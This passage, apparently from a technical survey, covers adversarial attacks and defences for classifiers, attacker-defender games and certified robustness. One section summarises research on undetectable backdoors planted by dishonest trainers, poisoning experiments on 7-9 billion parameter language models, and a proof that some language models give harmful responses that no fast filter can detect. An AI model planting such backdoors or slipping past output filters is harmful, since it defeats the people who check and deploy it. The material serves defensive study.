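In tests on 100 newly trained models, every part of the attack recovered its secret perfectly. The attack reduced robustness from 98% to 8% while staying within the limits the designers had set for attackers. Carlini had the language model GPT-4 write all of the attack code. The mask was easy to recover because each pixel could be tested separately, whereas a good cipher is built so that no part of the key shows up separately in the output.

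*Sitatapatra* (2019) has a more limited aim. It builds a key into each network so that adversarial examples for one network do not work on another with a different key. An attacker who lacks only the key, and can observe one system's inputs and outputs, can still attack that system with standard methods, but has to start again for each key. This would remove some of the advantage of scale that worried Schneier. The protection is weaker for cheap mass-market products, where giving each unit its own key would be impractical.

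Defenders can also keep secrets that involve no key, such as whether a model has any defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the value of hiding this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They considered attackers who compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and never query the target. Using nine attacks and 181 models, they found that these attackers generally do better when the substitute and target are either both defended or both undefended. One attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 percentage points with undefended substitutes, and by 17.2 points with a defended one.

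The defender can exploit this by sometimes using an undefended model, so that the attacker does not know which substitute to choose. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the best strategies for both sides with and without this secrecy. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy gained the defender nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding a design can make its flaws harder to find, but argues from long experience that secrecy has indirectly weakened systems.

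*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detection scheme that again uses a real key. The scheme rounds each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then compares the image's closest neighbours in the network's internal representation with its closest neighbours among the rounded images. An adversarial change tends to disturb the two sets of neighbours differently.

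The detector correctly classified 95% to 98% of images as altered or unaltered for 12 of 13 attacks, and 86% for blurring. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% when Kaul and colleagues tested attackers who knew everything except the secret bits and tried to make the two sets of neighbours agree. These attackers used a probability distribution over the unknown bits. An attacker who recovered the actual bits from the detector's answers might do better.

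The scheme therefore keeps much of its accuracy against an attacker who lacks only the key, but it falls far short of the cryptographic standard. An attacker with a 10% chance of escaping detection on each independent attempt would more likely than not escape at least once in seven attempts. The word "provable" in the title also has a limited meaning, because the main theorem guarantees a gap between altered and unaltered images only if the calculated ranges for the two do not overlap. The proof concerns the geometry of neighbouring images and does not show that defeating the detector requires solving any hard problem.

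## Games between an attacker and a defender with limited resources

The provable constructions in the previous section need either inputs that carry signatures or labels that follow a simple formula. Several groups have used games like the one in Garg and colleagues' work to study more broadly which learning tasks a defender can win at all when both sides have limited data and computing power.

### The rules

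Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, describe a game with three moves:

1. The defender trains a model *f* and shows it to the attacker, but may keep private notes.
2. The attacker sends a batch **x** of *q* inputs.
3. The defender raises an alarm (*b* = 1) or lets the batch through (*b* = 0).

Both sides can draw labelled examples of the task, up to a limit. Let err(**x**, *f*(**x**)) be the share of the batch that *f* gets wrong, ε a tolerated error rate and δ a small probability of failure. A defence must have three properties. Correctness means that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs:

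$$\Pr[R(f)\le\varepsilon]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Completeness means that a batch of ordinary inputs rarely sets off the alarm:

$$\Pr[b=0]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Soundness means that no attacker within the limits can often cause many errors without setting it off:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{err}(\mathbf x,f(\mathbf x))>\varepsilon \text{ and } b=0]\le\delta .$$

With ε = 1% and a batch of 1,000, the attacker has to cause more than 10 wrong answers without triggering the alarm. A defender who always raises the alarm satisfies soundness but not completeness.

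The attacker in this game may submit any input, with no perturbation set to restrict it, and an answer is wrong if it differs from that input's true label. This avoids the dispute over which changes an attacker may make, but it requires every possible input to have a true label. The game also lets the defender refuse to answer, which is not always practical.

### Arbitrary inputs and the right to abstain

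A defender who judges each input separately cannot win this game unless the model is perfect. A spammer who finds one explicit image that a filter misses can submit it a thousand times, and the filter will be wrong every time. A defender with an imperfect model therefore has to look at the whole batch of inputs.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that looking at the batch is enough for any class of finite VC dimension, if the classifier may abstain on some inputs. Their simplest example is a rule that labels the numbers in an unknown interval positive and all others negative. Suppose the training set has positive examples at 3 and 6, and the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 9. The ends of the interval must lie between 1 and 3 and between 6 and 9. A classifier that abstains in those two gaps can label every other number correctly.

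If the training set has no positive examples, the interval must fit inside one of the gaps between neighbouring examples, but it could be any of them. The defender abstains in any gap containing more than *k* inputs from the batch and answers "negative" everywhere else. The attacker can then cause at most *k* errors. With 10,000 training examples, a batch of 10,000 and *k* = 100, that is 1% of the batch. The attacker can make the defender abstain in at most 100 gaps, and a typical gap contains about one in 10,000 ordinary inputs, so the defender abstains on roughly 1% of ordinary inputs. A smaller *k* would mean fewer errors but more abstentions.

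The general algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier *h*, then searches the same class for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the batch. The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with *h* on the training examples, so when the search stops, Rejectron misclassifies at most a share ε of the batch. It also never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on new inputs from the same source.

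With *n* training examples, a batch of *n* inputs and VC dimension *d*, the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are each at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so a million examples bring both below 1%. The attacker may have unlimited computing power and know everything about the defender, which makes this guarantee resemble differential privacy more than encryption. An attacker who replaces 5% of a batch can raise the share of rejected inputs by at most 5 percentage points.

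Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples, in both the training set and the batch, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning, where the error is of order *d*/*n*. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is small for a neural network, lowering the bound to 10% would take nearly 7 billion labelled examples and a batch of the same size. The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled set, and nobody has one with guarantees for large networks.

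Waiting for a batch is practical in some settings. For example, a website can check the day's images every night and accept a delay in removing offensive ones. In tests on handwritten letters, a simple version of the method rejected mostly repeated errors, or mostly capital letters when the training set had only lower-case ones.

Gluch and Goldwasser point out that abstaining on single inputs is nearly equivalent to raising an alarm about a batch. A defender can raise the alarm when the classifier abstains too often, or abstain on every input in the batch when the alarm goes off. Abstaining on every input leaves the whole batch unclassified, however, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service gains more from it.

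### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, used a similar game to prove a theorem about every classification task that is learnable within a given budget. For each such task, at least one of these exists:

- **An adversarial defence**, which is correct, complete and sound against attackers with a smaller budget.
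- **A transferable attack**, which is a source of inputs that look ordinary and fool every defender with given resources. The attacker does not need to see the defender's model.
- **A watermark**, which lets the owner of a published model recognise copies of it. The owner holds secret questions that look like ordinary inputs. Someone who uses the published model and has little computing power gets them wrong, while someone who has trained a model independently can get them right.

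The proof sets up a game between a tester and an answerer. The tester supplies a model and some test questions. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the answerer those questions or ordinary inputs. The answerer wins on ordinary inputs if it makes few errors and raises no alarm, and on test questions if it makes few errors or raises the alarm. It also wins if the tester's model is inaccurate.

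Each player chooses from a finite number of programs of limited size. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a best random mixture of programs, and that the answerer has a fixed chance of winning when both use their best mixtures.

If that number is at least 19/24, or about 79%, the answerer's mixture provides a defence. The defender trains a model *f* as usual and runs the mixture on each incoming batch. The defender raises the alarm if the mixture does, or if the mixture's answers differ from those of *f* on more than a 3ε fraction of the batch.

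If the number is lower, the tester has questions that no small program can reliably answer or recognise. If someone with a larger budget who trains a model independently can answer them, the questions serve as a watermark. If nobody with that budget can, they are a transferable attack.

The theorem's guarantees are weak. The defence may raise a false alarm on up to 11/24 (about 46%) of ordinary batches and miss up to the same share of harmful ones. Tossing a coin would give 50% for both. A transferable attack has to succeed only one time in eight. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of which outcomes are possible than as a guarantee of useful protection.

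### The square of the attacker's budget

Głuch and colleagues conclude from the proof that, as a rule of thumb, a computing budget of about *T*² is enough to defend against an attacker with a budget of *T* whenever a defence exists under their assumptions.

A budget here is the number of logic gates in a circuit. There are at most about $2^{3T\log T}$ circuits with *T* gates, so a best mixture could involve an enormous number of them. But Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994 that a player can get close to the best result by choosing at random from a short list, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of the opponent's choices. Here the list contains about *T* log *T* circuits of *T* gates each, for a total of about *T*² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

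Unlike in encryption, the attacker has the computational advantage here, because doubling the attacker's computation can force the defender to quadruple theirs. A modern graphics chip can carry out an attack of 10¹² operations in less than a second. The square of that is 10²⁴ operations, hundreds of times the computation used for the record CIFAR-10 network of 2024. But the square of the attacker's computation, *T*², is only an upper limit on what the defender needs, and a particular task may have a defence that needs much less.

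The rule also offers a defender no practical method, because the proof shows that a suitable list of circuits exists but gives no feasible way to find it. Głuch and colleagues suggest that the failure of a defence with budget *T*² is evidence of a transferable attack, but by their own theorem, the reason could also be a watermark, or the defender could have picked the wrong circuit. The proof also shows only that the attacker's inputs look ordinary to circuits of about *T* gates, while the theorem states this for circuits of about *T*² gates.

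### An attack that fools every defender

Głuch and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption to build a task in which inputs can be hard enough to fool everyone without looking unusual. Such encryption lets anyone run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the program's output is also encrypted.

The inputs are points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre divides the positive points from the negative ones. Half of the inputs are plain points, and the other half are encrypted points, for which the right answer is an encryption of the label. A learner can estimate the line from the plain points and apply it to the encrypted points without seeing where they are.

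The attacker draws about 1/ε examples, enough to locate the line to within about ε. It then picks points very close to the estimated line, encrypts them and mixes them with an equal number of random plain points. Nobody without the key can tell that the encrypted points all lie where classification is hardest.

A defender with a budget of order 1/ε² can locate the line more precisely, but still misclassifies about 10ε² of the circle. The attacker draws the encrypted points from a band that covers only about ε of the circle, so the defender misclassifies a fraction of about 10ε of them. Since half the batch is encrypted, the overall error rate is about 5ε, which exceeds the permitted 2ε.

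With the constants in the formal proof, if ε is one in a billion, the attacker needs a budget of about 5 × 10¹⁴ and beats defenders with budgets up to 10¹⁶, or 20 times as much. If ε is above about 7 in 100 million, the attacker no longer has the smaller budget. The attack also does little damage, since five errors in a billion answers would rarely matter.

Encrypting the same label twice gives different results, so an encrypted input has many right answers. This means the task is not classification and does not prove that the three-way theorem needs its third case. A small change to the attack on Degwekar and colleagues' keyed task does prove this. In that task, the first bit reveals the label, and only someone with a secret key can work out the label from the remaining bits. The attacker encodes a random string together with a random final bit, then puts another random bit in front. Without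 the key, nobody can feasibly tell these inputs from ordinary ones. The first bit is now wrong half the time, and no feasible learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

Not every task has a transferable attack. When the VC dimension is bounded, a defender with only a polynomial budget can use the abstaining method to defend against all attackers. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack yields two very different sources of data that no program within a given budget can tell apart. Cryptographers can usually turn such a pair into a pseudorandom generator. It is unclear whether they can here, because producing the data requires examples from the task. The same difficulty affects the win-win theorem.

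### Detecting an attack and answering despite it

In the game so far, the defender only has to detect attacks. In a version that Gluch and Goldwasser call defence by mitigation, the defender sees the batch and returns new answers **y**, which may differ from *f*(**x**). The defender may still raise the alarm, but loses if it returns a **y** with many errors without doing so.

For classification, a defence that detects attacks exists exactly when a defence that mitigates them does. A defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them by returning *f*(**x**) with the same alarm, because the alarm goes off whenever *f* makes many errors.

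Conversely, a defender with a method of mitigation can use it to detect attacks. The defender runs the method and raises the alarm if the method does, or if its answers **y** differ from *f*(**x**) on more than 4ε of the batch. Suppose ε is 1% and the batch has 1,000 inputs. On ordinary inputs, *f* and **y** almost always have at most 20 errors each, so they differ on at most 40 inputs and there is no false alarm. If an attacker makes *f* wrong on more than 70 inputs without setting off the alarm, **y** differs from *f*(**x**) on at most 40 inputs, so **y** is wrong on more than 30. A sound method of mitigation almost never makes that many errors without raising the alarm, so such an attack almost never succeeds.

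Florian Tramèr published a related equivalence for small perturbations in 2022, but his conversion could take an infeasible amount of computation. The newer conversion preserves running time and the number of examples. So if attacks on a classification task are proven undetectable, a defender cannot get around this by trying to classify the attacked inputs correctly instead.

The argument fails for generative tasks, such as writing text, because two good answers to the same question can be completely different. Gluch and Goldwasser built a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Each question has a difficulty level *k*, and a valid answer is a question of level at least *k* + √*k*, rounded down. Reaching level *k* takes about *k* training examples, because each example contains a digital signature and the answer must include a proof that someone has collected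 enough different signatures. The proof does not reveal the signatures, so nobody can reuse them.

Suppose the defender's model can produce answers up to level 10,000. An attacker with only a few examples starts at level 1 and repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions. The levels rise as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on. After about 200 steps, the attacker has a question that the model cannot answer, and encrypts it. Ordinary data for this task also include encrypted questions, so no feasible detector can identify this one as unusually hard, even one given far more examples than the defender used for training.

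A defender who is allowed to give new answers can still win. Ignoring constants, an attacker who has far fewer than 10,000 examples must get hard questions from the model, and cannot get one above level 10,100. Answering a question at that level requires level 10,200. The defender has kept the original 10,000 signatures private and needs to draw only about 200 more examples after the batch arrives. The result relies on strong cryptographic assumptions about encryption, signatures and short proofs.

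The defender wins here because it moves last, using information the attacker lacks, as the user of a cipher does with a fresh key. The fresh examples help only because the attacker could not study the stronger model before choosing the question. A defender who published that model in advance would lose the advantage.

### Cryptography in the attacker's hands

The results so far assume that the defender trained the model honestly. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. For filters placed in front of an untrusted language model, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption,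 that some models respond harmfully to prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels of poisoned training examples. A secret rule decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour, and the model must learn this rule from the labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as well as the model learned it. If the rule is infeasible to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

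Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models memorised many of their training examples but had only 50% to 51% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders also performed at chance level.

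The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Finding these examples may be the main difficulty. Kaneko used an existing tool to search for triggers made of several secret strings. With three or more strings, the defender usually needed more examples than with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not protect against a trainer who sets the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training.

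### From constructed tasks to natural ones

Most of these results concern tasks or models designed to make a proof work. Ball and colleagues concede that their language models may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That theft is a good reason to take a contrived attack seriously when an adversary, such as a dishonest trainer, can create the conditions for it. It is less relevant to photographs, because nobody arranged their pixels to hide a cryptographic problem.

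However, cryptographic hardness can occur in a network without anyone planning it. Bogdanov and colleagues studied networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights, a standard way to reduce the size of data. They limited how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances, and assumed that inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, like pixel values. Even when the trainer is honest, such a network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but no feasible algorithm can find them under standard assumptions about lattices.

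This is a gap between the errors that exist and those an attacker can find, which Garg and colleagues had hoped to see outside their signature tasks. But these errors are the opposite of the panda example, because the input changes and the output barely moves. The proof does not show that small changes which alter a label are hard to find. It also relies on a fixed random first layer, which the networks researchers usually attack do not have.

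The three-way theorem applies to natural classification tasks, such as classifying photographs, but it does not identify which of the three exists for them, and nobody can calculate the best strategies in a game with so many possible programs. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks can generally transfer between defended image classifiers, whatever the details of the defences, which hints that a transferable attack may exist for photographs. But a transferable attack in the theorem's sense must also produce inputs that no defender with the given budget can tell from ordinary ones, and fooling several classifiers does not establish that.

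Gluch and Goldwasser discuss the conjecture that every task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. If this is true, each task would be either defensible or vulnerable for everyone with similar resources. That would include people, if they learn with limited resources as machines do. Their graded task refutes the conjecture if the attack must also work on models trained with slightly more data, since about 200 extra examples are enough to defeat the attack in the case above. The attack does transfer to models trained with the same amount of data, so the conjecture remains open for defenders with equal resources.

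## Guarantees borrowed from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on any one record in a database. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to classifiers, whose output should depend little on small changes to the pixels. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the classifier's computation and uses the privacy inequality to derive a certificate, a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction for a particular image. Unlike private training, PixelDP does not hide the training images.

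### From the privacy inequality to a certificate

The usual definition of differential privacy compares two databases that differ in one record. Lecuyer and colleagues instead compare an image *x* with every image *x′* within a chosen distance *L*, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly.

Suppose a randomised classifier gives each class *k* a score $A_k(x)$ between 0 and 1. Let $s_k(x)$ be the average of that score over the noise, and let the classifier answer with the class whose average is highest. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over *t* from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds *t*. Differential privacy bounds each of these probabilities, so

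$$s_k(x)=\int_0^1\Pr[A_k(x)>t]\,dt\le\int_0^1\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A_k(x')>t]+\delta\big)\,dt=e^{\varepsilon}s_k(x')+\delta .$$

The same inequality holds with *x* and *x′* exchanged. If *a* is the top class at *x* and *b* is any other class, then after the attack

$$s_a(x')\ge\frac{s_a(x)-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}},\qquad s_b(x')\le e^{\varepsilon}s_b(x)+\delta .$$

The answer cannot change if the lower bound for *a* is above the upper bound for *b*. Rearranging gives the certificate:

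$$s_a(x)>e^{2\varepsilon}s_b(x)+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

For example, let ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. If the two highest scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.57, so the image passes. An attack can lower the top score to no less than 0.48 and raise the other to no more than 0.34. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.71, so the image fails. The top score could then fall to 0.36 while the other rose to 0.42. The inequality therefore cannot rule out an adversarial example, though one may not exist.

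The certificate has no exceptions if the average scores are known exactly, even though δ is often thought of in privacy as a small chance that the guarantee fails. Here the δ term can shift an average score by at most δ, and the certificate's condition already allows for that shift.

### Noise inside the network

The noise can go on the pixels or on the output of an early layer. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation has to be

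$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where Δ is the largest factor by which the layers before the noise can stretch a distance. When the noise goes straight onto the pixels, Δ = 1. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 0.1, σ is 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

Any computation on differentially private output keeps the guarantee, provided it does not use the original data again. The defender therefore has to control Δ only for the layers before the noise, and the rest of the network can be as large and complicated as needed. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of Inception-v3, an existing classifier from Google.

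The defender estimates the average scores by running the network repeatedly with fresh noise. A database curator could not do this freely, because every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. But nobody needs to keep the pixels secret from the classifier's owner, so the defender can average as many runs as computing time allows. About 300 runs were typically enough to certify a CIFAR-10 prediction, and they took 0.42 seconds instead of 0.01. The limited number of runs leaves a small, adjustable probability that the certificate is wrong.

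Noise made the networks less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.5% without noise to 68.3% for a network built with an ℓ2 distance of *L* = 0.1, and to 37.7% with *L* = 1. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 95.5% to 87.0% with *L* = 0.1 and to 70.9% with *L* = 0.3.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it cannot exceed accuracy under an attack within the same limits. PixelDP's certified accuracy was about 60% on both collections for ℓ2 changes of about 0.1. That was the first certificate for a network of ImageNet's scale, but 0.1 is a small distance. An attacker within that limit could change one pixel value by 25 steps out of 255, or every value of a 299 × 299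 colour image by a twentieth of a step.

The network may have been much more robust than its certificates could prove. Under an attack of size 0.5, the ImageNet network with *L* = 0.1 was still more than 60% accurate, compared with 11% for the undefended one. A better attack might have lowered the defended network's accuracy.

### PixelDP in a vision transformer

Most later image networks are transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) applied PixelDP to such networks. They added the noise right after the layer that turns patches into lists of numbers, because ordinary attention has no fixed limit on how much it can increase the distance between two inputs. When they added the noise after the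 first attention block, accuracy stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they used. Training had adapted the network so that the noise no longer affected accuracy, and without a limit on how much distances could grow, no guarantee could be certified.

With the noise in the right place, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at *L* = 0.03 was 84.8% with Gaussian noise but 28.9% with Laplace noise, compared with 92.9% for a network without noise. The cause was PixelDP's rule for limiting the first layer's weights when the noise is Laplace. The rule adds up the sizes of many weights, and in the transformer it shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. When Yan and colleagues instead limited the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance, accuracy with Laplace noise rose to 85.5%.

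The standard privacy proof for Laplace noise did not cover the new limit. Converting one distance into the other would have cost a factor of 111, the square root of the 12,288 numbers to which the network adds noise. Yan and colleagues avoided this with a result from the privacy literature. Let *u* be the largest ℓ2 distance by which an attack can move those numbers, divided by the scale of the Laplace noise. The computation is then (ε, δ)-differentially private for

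$$\varepsilon=u\left(\frac{u}{2}+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right),$$

however many numbers there are. The repaired networks had a certified accuracy of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, and 91.6% on the house numbers of SVHN. They still needed 1.47 times as much noise as Gaussian networks with the same privacy parameters, so the result makes Laplace noise usable without making it the better choice. Each figure comes from a single training run.

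### A tighter certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dropped the privacy inequality and obtained much larger radii from the same kind of noise. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, lets an ordinary network classify each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the network gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$, no ℓ2 change smaller than

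$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

alters the answer. As before, Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. For the same noise and votes, the PixelDP certificate gives at most 0.20 for any choice of ε and δ.

The proof uses the worst case for the defender, which is the network whose votes change fastest among all those that choose the top class for 90% of the noisy copies. This network divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by *r* lowers the top class's share of its votes to Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5), which is 75% at *r* = 0.3 and 50% at *r* = 0.64. Because this network is consistent with the observed votes, those votes alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

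Half-spaces also had this role in the theorems about unavoidable adversarial examples. Those theorems assumed that the data themselves were Gaussian, but smoothing doesn't need that assumption because the defender adds the Gaussian noise.

Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 values by about 8 steps each on the 255-step scale. The network certified at 49% classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the one certified at 12% classified 44% correctly.

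The certificates take a lot of computation because the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics chip. *RRISE* (2026) tries to avoid this computation by training a network to predict the votes. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

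Answering without a certificate is much faster and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which an attacker can exploit. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the votes near a tie, so the classifier often abstains even though its true majority has not changed.

### Changes to every pixel

The certificate covers ℓ2 changes, but most experiments on CIFAR-10 let the attacker change every value by up to 8/255. A change of γ in each of *d* values has an ℓ2 length of γ√*d*, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 protects against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/√*d*. This is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.4/255 for an image with 150,528 values, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

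Better noise cannot improve this much if the noise is independent from one value to the next. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that if each value gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, the ℓ∞ radius is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

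This assumes that $p_A$ is at least one half and that the defender knows nothing about the network except the two probabilities. In the worked example, the limit is 5.1/255 for CIFAR-10, so no noise of this kind can do twice as well as Gaussian noise. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation is much worse, with a limit of 0.14/255.

The proof uses a network whose output depends only on the average of all the pixel values. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each of 3,072 values, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 2.3/255. An attacker who brightens every value by γ raises the average by exactly γ, so a change of a few brightness steps, each 1/255, exceeds the noise. In a larger image, the noise in the average is even smaller.

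Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels, but required the certificate to work for every possible network. Suppose it must give an ℓ∞ radius *r* whenever the top class leads by more than a share *g* of the votes. The noise then needs a variance of at least the order of

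$$\frac{r^2 d\,(1-g)}{g^2}$$

in 99% of the pixels. To protect every network, the noise around the original image must look much like the noise around any altered one. It must therefore be about as large as the attack in every direction the attacker can use. An ℓ∞ attack can have length *r*√*d* in at least *d*/2 directions at right angles to one another, so the noise has to be large in all of them at once.

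Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must eventually drown out the image as images get larger, but their theorem requires little noise at ordinary sizes. With the constant from their proof, a lead of 0.8 and *r* = 8/255, the root-mean-square noise per value must be at least 0.03 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.24 for an image with 150,528 values. The bound of Kumar and colleagues, which applies to independent noise, is higher. With votes of 0.9 and 0.1, it requires at least 0.78 on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise needs 1.36.

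A defender can get around both theorems if the classes remain recognisable in a smaller image. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 image reduces it to 32 × 32. An attacker who changes every original pixel by at most γ changes each average by at most γ, so smoothing the smaller image with the same noise and votes as in the example certifies robustness to changes of 3/255 per pixel instead of 0.4/255. However, the classifier loses any detail that the averaging removes. This is consistent with the theorems because the classifier can no longer be an arbitrary function of the original pixels.

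### Certificates from the network's structure

The defender can also use information about the network beyond its votes. *LipNeXt* uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a distance. If a two-class network answers according to the sign of *f*(*x*) and magnifies distances by at most *K*, no change to *x* smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can alter its answer. The certificate needs no noise or sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make it wrong.

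A useful *K* is hard to compute. Multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid bound, but if ten layers can each double a distance, the bound is 1,024, and a score of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.0006. LipNeXt therefore builds its layers from orthogonal matrices, which leave all distances unchanged, and from other operations that never increase them. *K* is then 1, and the same score certifies a radius of 0.6. Earlier Lipschitz models usually had at most 32 million parameters. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over the earlier models at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

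*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods based on Lipschitz constants as the undisputed state of the art for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Certified accuracy now

Smoothing has improved mainly because networks have become better at classifying noisy images. In a method by Carlini and co-authors, a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy copy before a standard classifier labels it. The proof still holds because the cleaning happens after the defender adds the noise.

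*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) builds on this method with a classifier that chooses the noise level separately for each image. The table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy at three fixed noise levels.

| Noise level | Unaltered | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
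| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros result from the sampling limit. With the 10,000 copies used here, the largest possible radius is 3.2 times the noise level, or 0.8 for a level of 0.25.

The usual proof assumes that the noise level is the same everywhere. Sun and colleagues proved that the level needs to be constant only within the certified radius. A second smoothed network sets the level and has its own certified radius, within which the level stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their error probabilities add up. Certification took about 60% longer than with a fixed level.

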